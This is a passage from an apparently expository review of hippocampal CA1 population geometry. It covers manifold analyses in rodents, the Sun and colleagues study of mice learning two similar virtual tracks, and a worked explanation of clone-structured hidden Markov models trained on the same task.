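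*Probing variability in a cognitive map using manifold inference from neural dynamics* (Low, Lewallen et al., 2018) introduced MIND, which builds a manifold from network states and the transitions between them, and applied it to hippocampal activity in rats doing a spatial task and a non-spatial one. The manifolds had few dimensions, and the task variables changed smoothly across them, but they had one more dimension than the measured behaviour could explain. This let activity take different paths on two runs through the same spot, and variation between trials that might have looked like noise followed these paths. At times the activity also left the states for the rat's current situation and passed through neighbouring states for past or future ones. The extra dimension may reflect an internal cognitive process, as Low and colleagues suggest, or behaviour that they did not measure.

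Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, did something similar in mice. They used miniscopes to image 452 to 547 CA1 cells in each of four mice as the animals ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track for water at either end. They analysed the activity with Laplacian eigenmaps, which, like Isomap, starts from each state's nearest neighbours. The activity fell into five clusters, which the population visited in a regular cycle. One cluster appeared twice per cycle, and closer analysis showed that it was two clusters.

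They then compared the clusters with the mouse's behaviour. Two clusters corresponded to drinking, one at each end of the track, and two to turning around, one at each end. The double cluster corresponded to running left and running right. Within each running state, the activity had an intrinsic dimension of 1 and no holes, like a line, and the order of states along the line gave the mouse's position. The analysis could not determine which end of the line corresponded to which end of the track. PCA did not reveal the separate clusters at all.

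Ordinary place-cell analysis would have merged drinking with turning because they happen in the same spot. The clusters also kept their arrangement across eight days of recording, even though the active cells overlapped by only 41 to 64% from day to day. A decoder could infer one mouse's position using the mapping between another mouse's activity and the track. *Single neuron representational drift in CA1* (2025) reports that PCA and CCA can also align manifolds from mice on circular tracks across days, environments and animals. As the previous section explained, CCA can match almost any two large populations, so it matters that the aligned manifold also predicted changes in the place tuning of cells left out of the alignment. *A universal hippocampal memory code across animals and environments* reports that, in rats learning a conditioning task in several settings, task-related activity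 kept a similar geometry across settings and animals even as the code for place changed.

A structure that all mice share might only reflect the track. To test whether the brain area also matters, Rubin and colleagues imaged the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area, in three mice on the same track. There, the two ends of the track produced the same states. A cell that fired early in a leftward run also fired early in a rightward run, so the activity reflected how far the mouse had run, regardless of direction. In CA1, the two ends and the two directions stayed distinct. The same behaviour on the same track therefore produced different structures in the two areas.

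### Counting towers

On a plain track, almost everything the manifold encodes is visible to the mouse or follows from its own movement. In 2021 a Princeton team that included Edward Nieh and Manuel Schottdorf tested whether CA1 activity is also organised by a quantity the animal has to remember. Seven mice ran along the stem of a virtual T-maze under a two-photon microscope. Bright towers appeared at random on the left and right walls, and the mouse earned a reward by turning at the end towards the side with more towers. The evidence at any moment is the difference between the two counts so far. After five towers on the right and two on the left, it is three in favour of the right.

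The team measured how much information each cell's activity carried about position, evidence and the combination of the two. Of the cells they imaged, 29% carried significant information about the combination, 16% about position only and 6% about evidence only. About half carried no detectable information about any of these. A cell tuned to the combination might fire two-thirds of the way along the stem, but only when the right side leads by about three. Most of these cells had one or two fields, with an average of 1.7. More cells were tuned to both position and evidence than would be expected if the two kinds of tuning were independent. To test whether these cells were place cells that only appeared to be tuned to the combination, the team randomised one variable while keeping the other. About 90% of the cells carried significantly more information about the combination than about position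 or evidence alone, while 9.8% were indistinguishable from place cells.

The population's activity had an intrinsic dimension of about four to six, so position and evidence account for only some of it. To find out what else matters, the team predicted the coordinates of states on a five-dimensional manifold from different pairs of variables. Adding the mouse's velocity to its position improved the prediction, but adding elapsed time did not. The mouse's view angle can also reflect the evidence if the mouse drifts towards the right wall as the count begins to favour the right, so a manifold that seems to encode evidence might really encode posture. But view angle and evidence together predicted the coordinates better than view angle and shuffled evidence did, so evidence contributes something that view angle does not. With seven mice, the test could give this result (P = 0.016) only if every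 mouse showed the effect.

Mice learn this task in stages. In an earlier stage, towers appear on only one side, so seeing one tower is enough to know the answer. In four mice at that stage, the manifold's dimension was about 4.2 (confidence interval 4.0 to 4.5), significantly lower than in the full task. This fits the idea that the dimension grows with the demands of the task, though the mice in the easier version had also had less training.

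According to *(R)evolving Geometry of Condensed Generalized States in the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a 2026 conference abstract, dimension-reduction techniques applied to hippocampal maps tend to capture chance features of a single data set. The Princeton team guarded against this in two ways. They fitted the manifold on some trials and used it to reconstruct activity in others, and they removed one cell, built the manifold from the rest and predicted the removed cell's activity. Noise specific to one trial or one cell can't improve either prediction.

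### The video control

The team also ran MIND on the video that a mouse saw during one session, treating each frame's pixel values as neural activity, and again found a low-dimensional manifold. Luminance, the overall brightness of the scene, varied smoothly across it because bright towers light up the view as the mouse passes. The manifold did not represent evidence, since no single frame shows how many towers the mouse has passed. The manifold built from the same mouse's neurons had evidence laid out in order but no gradient of luminance.

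The comparison rules out the simplest explanation of the neural manifold, that CA1 activity merely mirrors the structure of the visual scene. If it did, luminance would have dominated the manifold. The absence of luminance is less certain than the presence of evidence, because the team judged that absence from a three-dimensional picture of activity that has about five dimensions, and the omitted dimensions could contain some luminance signal. Even so, evidence is a latent state, so the mouse's brain must have carried it forward.

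The same control works especially well for an artificial network because the researcher has a full record of its inputs. If structure appears in the hidden activity but not in the inputs, the network added it.

The Princeton team found that the geometry was similar across mice. Rubin and colleagues had warned that this might not hold in harder tasks, where animals have more room to adopt different strategies and so build different structures. It evidently held in the towers task, although all the mice had gone through similar training towards a single correct strategy.

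### One area further on

CA1 sends much of its output to the subiculum, the next area along the hippocampal loop. In *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus*, Nakai, Kitanishi and Mizuseki (2024) used silicon probes to record spikes from both areas in rats as they alternated between the arms of a T-maze, returning to a start box each time. The team analysed 302 CA1 cells from eight rats and 282 subicular cells from nine. That is only about 20 cells per session, whereas imaging provides hundreds.

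In Isomap embeddings, activity in both CA1 and the subiculum traced a figure of eight, the shape of the rats' route. Using persistent homology, the team found two to three rings on average, where a figure of eight has two. The intrinsic dimension was about 3.1 in CA1 and 5.2 in the subiculum, and the difference remained after the team equalised the range of the cells' firing rates. They could decode the rat's position and speed from the manifold in either area. They could also decode which arm the rat would choose next while it was still in the start box, even after matching the directions in which the rats faced before left and right turns.

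Position and speed could be decoded more accurately from the subiculum than from CA1, but much of that advantage came from subicular cells firing about four times as often. When the researchers randomly deleted 75% of the subicular spikes, position decoding became worse than in CA1 and speed decoding was no better. A downstream area would still benefit from the extra spikes. Comparisons with networks need caution, though, because a network unit has no spike count and its activity can be as precise as the computer allows.

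Nakai and colleagues then trained a decoder on one rat's manifold and applied it to another's after rotating the two into alignment. The decoder performed better than chance between rats and between CA1 and the subiculum. A decoder trained on rats in an open box also worked on the T-maze for the subiculum, but not for CA1. The geometry in CA1 seems to depend more on the task, so it is important to train a network on the same maze as the mouse.

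Estimates of the dimension of CA1 activity differ widely between these experiments.

| Study | Behaviour | Animals | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | running one way on a straight track | mice | about 1 |
| Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues | running round a circular track | one mouse | about 2 |
| Nakai and colleagues | alternating in a T-maze | rats | 3.1 |
| Nakai and colleagues | exploring an open box | rats | 3.6 |
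| Princeton team | T-maze, towers on one side | mice | 4.2 |
| Princeton team | T-maze, towers on both sides | mice | 4 to 6 |

The estimated dimension rises with the amount an animal has to keep track of, but the studies also differ in species, recording method, number of cells and analysis. The rat estimates vary between sessions with a standard deviation of more than 1, so they don't distinguish the two rat tasks. Comparisons within a study, such as between the two versions of the towers task, are safer than rankings across the table. For the same reason, a network with a dimension of 5 would not be a poor model of CA1 merely because one laboratory measured 3.

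### Maps that take days to form

The mice of Rubin and colleagues had already had eight sessions on the track before the recordings, and the Princeton mice had been trained too. Wei Guo, Matthew Wilson and colleagues at MIT started with unfamiliar mazes to see a manifold form. According to MIT News' *Study suggests how the brain, with sleep, learns meaningful maps of spaces*, they imaged hundreds of CA1 cells while mice wandered through simple mazes of various shapes, without reward, for about 30 minutes a day over several days. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animal learns the layout without any immediate reason to use it.

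Place cells appeared immediately and changed little afterwards, but the manifold changed a great deal. On the first day it did not look like the maze. By the fifth it did, though more as a schematic outline than an exact plan. The cells that changed were only weakly tuned to place. Over the days, their activity became correlated with particular patterns of activity in the rest of the population, which the team calls "mental locations". Rubin and colleagues had used a similar idea, the internal tuning curve, which plots a cell's activity against the state of the network instead of the animal's position.

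A small example shows how weakly spatial cells could link separate place fields into a map. Suppose each of three places activates its own place cell at a level of 1 and no other cells. Every pair of places is then 1.41 units apart in the state space, so the distances don't show that the first two places are neighbours and the third is far away. If a fourth cell fires at a level of 1 in both of the first two places, those two remain 1.41 apart, but each is now 1.73 from the third. The fourth cell is a poor guide to position because it fires in two places, but it makes neighbouring places closer together in the state space than distant ones. *Latent learning drives sleep-dependent plasticity in distinct CA1 subpopulations*, an earlier account of the work, describes weakly spatial cells as linking discrete place fields into a map.

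This gives researchers a reason to keep cells that fail a test for place tuning, which many studies discard. Levy, Carrillo-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics*, go further and propose that the hippocampus encodes space through the pattern of which cells fire together, without needing reliable place fields. The half of the Princeton cells with no detectable tuning to position or evidence might also contribute to the manifold through their coactivity.

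A mouse on its fifth visit to a maze may also run faster or cover the arms more evenly, and either could make the manifold look more like the maze without any change in what the hippocampus has learned. The MIT team's sleep experiment is less affected by this problem. Mice explored a new maze twice on the same day, with a three-hour break during which some slept and the others were kept awake. The map improved significantly in the mice that slept and did not improve in the others, although both groups had the same time to explore. Individual cells in the sleeping group also became better tuned to places and to patterns of network activity.

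Time and experience alone were therefore not enough. Sleep might matter because the hippocampus replays earlier routes while the animal rests, which would give weakly tuned cells more chances to link up with the others. But keeping a mouse awake also tires and stresses it, and a tired mouse may explore differently on its second visit. Distinguishing these explanations would require disrupting replay while leaving sleep intact. The result also complicates comparisons with networks, because a network trained only on the sequence of scenes from each session has nothing that corresponds to the hours in between.

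### The origin of the shape

Rubin and colleagues caution that dimension and topology can reflect the animal's behaviour or the stimuli it met, and need not be inherent to the circuit. Their example of an inherent structure is a ring, formed by the activity of head-direction cells in the mouse thalamus and a connected cortical area. The ring appeared both while the animals foraged and during REM sleep, when no real heading could produce it. Tuning curves derived entirely from sleep could decode the direction the awake mouse was facing.

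CA1 offers a looser parallel. Nakai and colleagues plotted activity during ripples, the brief bursts that accompany replay, in rats sleeping after the T-maze task. CA1 activity lay close to the waking manifold and matched many parts of the maze, while subicular activity lay further away, mostly nearest the states for the reward areas. The CA1 states therefore persist to some extent when the rat is not running, but this doesn't show that CA1 generates them, because input from CA3 continues during sleep.

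CA1 cells have few connections with one another, so it is hard to see how they would accumulate a count of towers on their own. The Princeton recordings would look much the same if the cortex kept the count and sent the result to CA1, or if CA1 combined a cortical count with a position signal from CA3. How well a region's manifold predicts firing also doesn't show whether the structure originates there. In rats, the subicular manifold predicted the firing of individual CA1 cells better than the CA1 manifold did, although the subiculum is downstream of CA1. Esparza, Quintanilla and colleagues, in *Cell-type-specific manifold analysis discloses independent geometric transformations in the hippocampal spatial code*, found ring manifolds in both the deep and superficial layers of CA1 in mice, but with different geometry. The difference might come from processing within each layer or from the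 input each receives.

In Northwestern University's *Hippocampus Creates ‘Shapes of Knowledge’*, Nieh described the result as showing that the hippocampus maps what an animal is thinking "when it's trying to make a decision". The best support for a link to decisions comes from the order in which cells fired. The Princeton team found groups of three cells whose firing in sequence predicted the mouse's turn better than groups from data with shuffled trials. All three cells firing in order was a better predictor than the first two firing without the third. For sequences that predicted a left turn, if the third cell stayed silent after the other two had fired, the mouse turned right more often than expected from the shuffled data.

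This links the path of activity across the manifold to the choice on a single trial, which trial averages cannot do. The link could arise because the mouse reads its decision from CA1, because another area makes the decision and sends CA1 a copy, or because the mouse is already leaning towards one side. An experimenter's decoder proves only that the information is present, and the neurons that receive CA1's output may use other parts of the activity. It is even less clear whether the mice in the MIT experiments used the information in CA1, since they had no goal to reach and the team tested no behaviour. The experiments did not show whether the mice that slept would have found their way through the maze faster than those that stayed awake.

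## How CA1 activity changed as mice learned two similar tracks

Unlike the MIT team, Sun and colleagues gave their eleven mice a rule to learn. They recorded every lick and thousands of CA1 cells from the first session in the corridor until the mice mastered the rule, which took nine daily sessions on average.

### The corridor and its rule

Each mouse, its head held in place, ran on a polystyrene ball floating on air, in front of three screens showing a 230-centimetre virtual corridor. Grey wood grain covered most of the walls. From 60 to 100 centimetres the walls carried the indicator cue, which Janelia describes as a pattern of stripes or dots. The near reward zone began at 130 centimetres and the far zone at 180. Each was 20 centimetres long and had its own pattern. A brick wall marked the end of the corridor, after which the screens went dark for two seconds and the mouse started again.

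On near trials the mouse could get a drop of water in the near zone, and on far trials in the far zone. Only the cue showed which kind of trial it was, and the rest of the corridor looked the same on both. Within a single run, the mouse also passed four grey stretches that looked alike: before the cue, between the cue and the near zone, between the two zones, and after the far zone. The cue stayed hidden until the mouse had run 20 centimetres, so at the start the mouse could not tell the trial type by looking ahead.

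Before seeing the corridor, the mice spent about five sessions in the dark learning to run for water, and the experimenters excluded any that ran too little. For the first few sessions with the screens on, mice received water whenever they passed the correct zone. After that, they had to lick there to get it. Licking elsewhere was not penalized, so a mouse that licked all the way down the corridor would still have received all the water, and learning the rule only saved it effort.

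### Four ways of licking

At first the mice licked all the way down the corridor. Within two or three sessions, every mouse had narrowed its licking to the areas around the two reward zones. The mice then learned to stop licking once they had drunk, which Sun and colleagues call the lick-stop strategy. This made their behaviour on near trials almost perfect, but on far trials they still began licking at the near zone and often continued until they got the reward at the far one. Finally, as experts, the mice stopped licking at the near zone on far trials.

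The expert strategy is the first that requires a mouse to remember the cue, because in the grey stretch before the near zone it must recall which pattern was on the walls a moment earlier. The three earlier strategies don't need this memory. For example, to stop licking after a drink, a mouse only needs to know that it has drunk.

To measure each strategy's contribution, the team drew up an idealised pattern of licks along the track for each one. They used linear regression to fit all four patterns to the real licking, then left out one pattern at a time and refitted. Each strategy's score, called the coefficient of partial determination, is the fraction by which including its pattern reduces the error. If the error is 80 with the lick-stop pattern and 100 without it, lick-stop scores (100 − 80)/100, or 0.2. The four strategies' scores peaked in the order described above, but the mice moved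 through the strategies at very different speeds. Licking at both zones was the dominant strategy for 2.0 sessions on average, with a reported spread of 2.5.

Together, the four patterns explained 36.5% of the variance in licking, which Sun and colleagues consider normal for behaviour in a complex task. The remaining variance, almost two-thirds, comes from chance or from habits that the four patterns don't describe, so the stages are best understood as overlapping tendencies.

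### The order in which the corridors came apart

The team recorded an average of 4,682 cells per mouse in each session and could follow 3,954 of them across sessions. They realigned the microscope each day using light reflected off the implanted glass and a stack of reference images from the first session. They kept only cells that their software detected in at least half of a mouse's sessions. This guards against false matches, but it would exclude a cell that began to fire late in training.

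For each type of trial, the researchers averaged each cell's activity in 5-centimetre bins along the track, using only moments when the mouse ran faster than 5 centimetres a second. They then correlated the population vector at each position on near trials with the one at each position on far trials.

By the second session, many cells already had clear place fields, which together covered the whole track. Most of the cells' activity still reflected what the mouse could see. Cells tended to fire at similar positions on near and far trials, except at the cue, where the walls differed. A cell that preferred one grey stretch also fired moderately in the others.

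CA1 activity diverged first between the grey stretches of the track. In most mice, activity in these stretches was moderately correlated in the first session but significantly less so by the third, so CA1 now distinguished positions that looked the same. Activity at the same position on near and far trials then began to diverge, generally in the stretch before the far zone first and in the stretch before the near zone later. Activity in the cue region, which differed between near and far trials from the outset, became more different. By the end, the population vectors for most of the track were nearly orthogonal between the two kinds of trial, with correlations near zero.

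The beginning and end of the track were exceptions. Activity at the beginning became more similar between near and far trials, while the similarity at the end did not change significantly. This is what the task predicts if CA1 separates two situations only when they lead to different futures. At the beginning, the mouse does not know which kind of trial it is in. At the end, it could remember where it drank, but the wall, the dark and a new trial of unknown type follow either way. The increase at the beginning also rules out noisier recordings as the explanation for the lower correlations elsewhere, because noise should have lowered the correlations at the beginning too.

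Of the two later separations, the one in the stretch before the far zone came first. A memory of drinking would be enough to tell near and far trials apart there, because the mouse has just drunk on near trials but not on far trials. Only the stretch before the near zone requires a memory of the cue. If CA1 merely carried a fading trace of the cue, near and far trials should have differed most in the grey stretch right after it, not 50 centimetres further on. The neural changes therefore came in the same order as the licking strategies, in which mice first used having drunk and later the cue.

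A passive trace of drinking does not fit all the results either. At the end of the track, a mouse on a far trial has just drunk, whereas one on a near trial drank at least 50 centimetres earlier. A simple trace would make activity there differ between the two trial types, but in most mice it stayed similar. The results fit better with states that depend on what comes next.

Some of the separation before the reward zones could reflect how the mice were moving, because mice slow down and lick when they expect water, and both their running speed and licking changed over learning. Leaving out moments below 5 centimetres a second removes the stationary periods but not differences in speed above that threshold. The separation of the grey stretches by the third session is harder to explain by movement, because it also includes stretches away from the reward zones.

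### From a hub to a ring that splits

Sun and colleagues also fitted a single three-dimensional UMAP plot to all the imaging frames from a mouse's sessions. They describe in detail one mouse that passed through every stage. In the first session, its activity formed clusters for the different cues but had little other structure. On the second day, the plot had a central hub for all the grey stretches, with spokes leading to the cue, the reward zones and the dark interval. Activity kept returning to the hub, as expected if CA1 represented all the grey walls as one place.

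By the third session, the hub had opened into a ring. The dark interval between trials closed the ring by joining the end of one trial to the start of the next. Later, part of the ring split into two strands, one for each kind of trial, that rejoined at their ends. A separate cloud of points corresponded to moments when the mouse stood still, mostly while drinking or just afterwards. The team compares the shape to a diamond ring with a split band, where the cloud is the diamond. They speculate that the cloud is related to replay, which imaging at ten frames a second is too slow to show.

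The ring may reflect only the shape of the track. The split between the two strands is more informative, since nothing on the walls beyond the cue distinguishes them. UMAP can distort distances. It also used correlation here to decide which frames were close together, so its agreement with the correlation matrices is not independent confirmation.

### Changes in single cells

Two kinds of change in individual cells produced the separation. Cells that had fired in several grey stretches narrowed to fewer, sometimes to just one. The team measured this with an entropy,

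H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of a cell's activity that falls in position bin i. A cell that fires equally in four bins scores 2 bits, and one that fires in a single bin scores 0. Among cells tuned to grey stretches, scores fell between the first and third sessions.

Later, cells became splitters. Some had been silent and began to fire at one place on one kind of trial. Others had fired on both kinds and went quiet on one of them. To sort the cells, the team compared each cell's peak activity on near and far trials:

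D = |A_near − A_far| / max(A_near, A_far)

A cell with a peak of 4 on near trials and 1 on far trials has a D of 0.75. They plotted each cell's D against the correlation between its activity along the track on near trials and on far trials. A cell with low D and high correlation behaves like an ordinary place cell, and one with high D is a splitter. A remapping splitter, their term for a cell with low D and low correlation, fires equally strongly on both kinds of trial but in different places.

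Over training, the share of splitters rose and the share of place-like cells fell, while remapping splitters stayed rare. Cells that preferred the start or end of the track soon became clear place cells. Cells that preferred areas near the reward zones began as place-like and gradually turned into splitters. The cut-offs between the categories were arbitrary, and many cells fell between them. Sun and colleagues therefore propose the name "state cells" for neurons whose role changes with what the animal has learned. Bingman considers this challenge to the usual cell types one of the study's more important implications.

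They call the finished map an orthogonalized state machine. A state machine is a set of discrete states with rules for moving between them. The orthogonal vectors show that the map separates the two kinds of trial, but not that it consists of discrete states, because a smoothly changing code could be just as orthogonal. The better evidence for discrete states comes from the team's experiments with a changed corridor.

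### New cues and a longer corridor

Three of the eleven mice then learned new indicator cues. The team introduced four new pairs of patterns, one pair at a time. Each session began with five to ten minutes of the original cues, so that the team could compare the same cells under both sets. The mice needed an average of 147 trials to reach 75% accuracy with a new pair, compared with 483 for the original pair. At the usual 124 trials per session, that is a little over one day of training instead of about four.

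For each trial type, CA1 activity with the new cues closely matched activity with the old cues everywhere except at the cue itself. The unchanged walls explain part of this match, but it also held in the middle of the track, where near and far trials look identical yet had come to produce different activity. After the new near cue, CA1 entered the pattern it had developed for the original near trials, so the mouse had linked the new cue to existing activity states.

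It is less clear that the reused map made learning faster. These mice already knew that each run gives one reward and that the pattern near the start determines where, and that knowledge alone might let them learn a new pair of tracks quickly. Training mice on the same rule in a corridor that looks different throughout would be a better test. The statistical evidence is also weak. The test (P = 0.039) compared three original learning periods with eleven later ones as if they were independent, though all came from the same three mice.

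In the other probe, the team lengthened the corridor to 330 centimetres by adding 50 centimetres of grey before each reward zone. This moved the start of the near zone to 180 centimetres, where the far zone usually began. Three mice ran one of these trials after every five or six normal ones. They tended to start licking where the reward zone would normally have been, although the walls there were still grey.

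On long near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near zone kept firing throughout the added stretch. On long far trials, activity instead moved on to cells that normally fired before the far zone, although the mouse had not yet passed the near zone. When the near zone appeared, activity jumped back to the pattern for that zone.

If the cells had tracked only distance from the start, the added stretch would have activated the cells that normally fire at that distance. That would explain the far trials, since the mouse is usually in grey between the zones at 150 to 180 centimetres, but not the near trials, where the earlier pattern persisted. On both trial types, CA1 settled into the pattern that usually comes just before water, so the cells might be signalling expected reward more than inferred position. The jump back on far trials fits that idea less well, because no water is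 due in the near zone on a far trial.

Sun and colleagues conclude that activity settles into discrete states when the mouse is uncertain. They base this on comparing where each cell fired on long and normal trials, with cells pooled from three mice. These averages would look much the same whether activity switched abruptly on every run or drifted from one pattern to the other at slightly different points on different runs.

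### Differences between mice

The learning trajectory is also an average, and individual mice varied widely. In the first session, activity was strongly decorrelated in some mice and highly correlated in others. The preprint, *Learning produces a hippocampal cognitive map in the form of an orthogonalized state machine* (2023), described activity in the grey stretches as moderately correlated at first in all animals. The published article changed this to most mice and added that some animals may learn differently. Janelia's summary describes all the animals as learning in the same sequence. That description refers to their licking, but it is still more confident than the article.

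The published statistics give little information about this variation. The difference between the stretches before the two reward zones looks very reliable (P = 0.0001), but that test used 97 sessions from eleven mice, and sessions from one mouse are not independent. The team also measured how long each region took to fall to a correlation of 0.3. This is a fairer test of the order in which the regions changed because it uses one value per mouse.

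The team has published the imaging data, which others could use to work out how many mice followed the average order. So far, papers have reused the data or methods for other purposes. *CalM* (2026) used about 160,000 neurons from 39 of the sessions to train a general model of calcium activity, and *CAPT* (2026) included the recordings in the data for a model meant to transfer between datasets and species. *NeuroLens* (2026) adapted the study's regression on learning stages and its population-vector analysis to recordings from another mouse, which was learning a visual choice task. It could not test the order of separation that Sun and colleagues found, because it used one animal and a different task.

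### Whether the task needs a hippocampus

Bingman finds it striking that the neural changes progressed alongside the behaviour, but questions how far the findings extend beyond the laboratory. The hippocampus evolved in animals that move freely through complicated places, and a head-fixed mouse on a virtual linear track does little that resembles navigation. Bingman contrasts the task with a rat searching for a hidden platform in a pool and a homing pigeon using familiar landmarks to reach its loft. In Bingman's view, the modelling results may be more useful to AI engineers than to researchers studying natural behaviour.

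Bingman also argues that a mouse could probably learn the task without an intact hippocampus. The cue is a visual pattern that indicates whether water will come sooner or later, and the mouse never has to work out a route. It also needs to remember the cue only briefly, because the near zone is 30 centimetres past the end of the cue, a distance the mouse covers in at most six seconds at the speeds included in the analysis. Bingman concedes that the hippocampus may still register the corridor and its reward sites even if the mouse doesn't need it for the task. If so, the recordings still describe well how CA1 organises experience, but they don't establish that the mice used that organisation to decide where to lick.

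Some evidence from other settings bears on the first doubt. The Transmitter's *expanded view of hippocampal function comes into focus* describes unpublished recordings from monkeys in which hippocampal neurons mapped not only location but other information that mattered for behaviour. Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, imaged CA1 in freely moving mice that chose their own routes to find water and return home. Groups of CA1 cells distinguished overlapping routes, so separate codes for shared ground also occur in freely moving mice, although these mice had no arbitrary cue to remember and no identical corridors to tell apart.

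## Models trained on the same two tracks

To find out what kind of learning could have produced the changes in CA1, Sun and colleagues trained several models on a simplified version of the corridor. All but one were trained to predict what comes next on the track. The exception, a spiking network, had no explicit task and adjusted its connections as the sequence arrived. The team then correlated each model's internal activity on near trials with its activity on far trials at each position, as they had done with the mice's cells. They checked whether activity on the two kinds of trial ended up uncorrelated, and where in the corridor it diverged first.

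### The corridor as a string

The team divided the track into 10-centimetre segments and gave each one a symbol. Grey wall is 1, the near and far cues are 2 and 3, and the wall patterns of the near and far reward zones are 4 and 5. Water is 6, the brick wall is 7, and the dark interval is 0, repeated three times. The two kinds of trial then look like this:

| Part of the track | Near trial | Far trial |
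|---|---|---|
| Grey before the cue | 1, six times | 1, six times |
| Cue | 2, four times | 3, four times |
| Grey before the near zone | 1, three times | 1, three times |
| Near zone | 4, then 6 | 4, then 4 |
| Grey before the far zone | 1, three times | 1, three times |
| Far zone | 5, then 5 | 5, then 6 |
| Grey after the far zone | 1, twice | 1, twice |
| Brick wall | 7 | 7 |
| Dark interval | 0, three times | 0, three times |

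A mouse in a reward zone sees the wall pattern and drinks at the same time, but the model can take only one symbol per step. The team therefore split the rewarded zone into two steps and put the pattern before the water, because a mouse can see the zone before reaching it.

The string leaves out much of what the mouse experiences. It assumes a constant running speed, and water arrives regardless of licking. The mouse could see the cue from 20 centimetres into the corridor, but the model receives it only at 60 centimetres. The model is also penalized equally for wrong predictions about water and grey wall, so any separation between near and far trials must come from prediction rather than reward.

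The cue is random, so no model can predict it, but a model that keeps track of where it is can predict everything after the cue. Of the 26 symbols in a trial, 12 occur in situations that both kinds of trial share, namely the six greys at the start and everything after the far zone. The other 14 differ between the two kinds in what the mouse sees or in what will follow. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish 12 + 14 + 14 = 40 situations using eight symbols, and 20 of the situations look grey.

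### One grey symbol, two clones

In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021), George, Rikhye and colleagues describe the clone-structured causal graph (CSCG), which was designed for this kind of ambiguity. They illustrate the problem with two sequences of events, A→C→E and B→C→D. A model that represents only the present event can't tell at C whether E or D comes next, so it gives A→C→D a high probability even though that sequence never occurs. If the model has two copies of C, one reached from A and the other from B, it can predict the next event correctly.

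A CSCG is a kind of hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, the world is always in some hidden state, each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each other state, and each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Usually the model has to learn both sets of probabilities. In a CSCG, each hidden state produces only one symbol, so the model has to learn only the transition probabilities. The states that share a symbol are called its clones. Sun and colleagues gave each of the eight symbols 100 clones, which makes 800 hidden states and a table T of 800 × 800 transition probabilities. The full CSCG also represents the agent's actions. Sun and colleagues' model leaves them out, which makes it what George and colleagues call a cloned hidden Markov model.

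The fixed link between clones and symbols greatly reduces computation. When a cue follows grey in the input, the model uses only the 100 × 100 transitions from grey clones to that cue's clones, a sixty-fourth of the table.

The Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of expectation maximisation, learns the transitions by repeating two steps:

1. Expectation. Using the current T, estimate which clone was active at each moment, given the whole sequence. A forward pass computes α_u(n), which measures how well clone u at moment n fits everything up to then. A backward pass computes β_v(n+1), which measures how well clone v fits everything that came later. The expected use of the transition from u to v at moment n is proportional to α_u(n) · T(u,v) · β_v(n+1).
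2. Maximisation. Set the new T(u,v) to the expected number of moves from u to v, divided by the expected number of moves out of u.

A track only three symbols long shows how this produces two states for the same grey wall. Half the trials are near trials, with the sequence near cue, grey, water. The other half are far trials, with the sequence far cue, grey, dry. A model with a single grey state can only give water a probability of one half after grey.

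Suppose grey has two clones, g1 and g2, and their random starting probabilities lean slightly one way. The near cue leads to g1 with probability 0.6 and to g2 with 0.4, and the far cue does the reverse. g1 leads to water with probability 0.6 and g2 with 0.4. On a near trial, the route through g1 has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the route through g2 has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expectation step assigns g1 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the near trials' grey and, by symmetry, 31% of the far trials' grey. The maximisation step then sets the probabilities of moving from the near cue to g1 and from g1 to water at 0.69 each. Each round squares the odds in favour of g1 on near trials, from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1, 25.6 and 657.

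| Rounds of learning | Probability that the near cue leads to g1 | Probability given to water on a near trial | Cosine between near and far grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The last column compares the grey on near trials with the grey on far trials when the probabilities of g1 and g2 are taken as the activity of two cells. Sun and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using all the clones.

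If the starting probabilities were exactly one half, the odds would be 1, and squaring them would leave them at 1. The split therefore depends on small chance differences in the starting probabilities, which is one reason to run such a model many times.

In this example, prediction can't improve unless the cosine between the two greys falls. The model's forecast is an average of what g1 and g2 lead to, weighted by how probable each is. It gets close to certainty only when the wrong clone has almost no probability, and the representations of the two greys are then nearly orthogonal. A CSCG therefore more or less has to keep them orthogonal to predict both tracks well.

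The backward pass lets the water, which comes after the grey, influence which clone the model assigns to the grey. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), which uses the CSCG as a component in a larger model of flexible behaviour, describes this as passing disambiguating information back to earlier states. A mouse learning by anything like Baum–Welch would have to reassign a stretch of corridor after leaving it, perhaps during replay. George and colleagues give replay a role in their theory, but in a later clean-up stage called Viterbi training. That stage finds the single most likely path of states through the data and re-estimates the transitions from that path alone, which removes clones the model doesn't need.

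Before the two-track recordings, George and colleagues had tested the CSCG on simulated mazes. In one, an agent wandered for 50,000 steps through a room with 48 locations but only four colours, and the CSCG recovered the layout using exactly 48 states. In a figure-of-eight maze, it learned separate clones for the shared stem depending on the route, much as splitter cells do. After partial training on several rooms that looked alike, only some of its clones distinguished the rooms, and the overlap in clone activity between rooms was lowest after full training. These simulations had therefore already shown that the CSCG separates look-alike places gradually.

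### The clone model on the two tracks

Sun and colleagues trained the CSCG on batches of 20 randomly chosen trials, with 20 rounds of Baum–Welch for each batch. They drew the learned transitions as a graph, keeping only the clones that the model used for the two tracks. The graph resembled the mice's split ring, with one chain of states for the shared parts of a trial and separate branches for the near and far versions of the middle. During training, the correlation between near and far trials fell through stages that closely resembled those in CA1.

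By the end of training, the mice's near–far correlations were still slightly higher than those of the fully separated models. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mice were still learning. An explanation at least as simple is that some real cells may respond to grey wood grain itself, on any trial, whereas two grey clones in the model share nothing. A few such cells would keep the correlation above zero however long training went on.

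### Predicting well without separating the tracks

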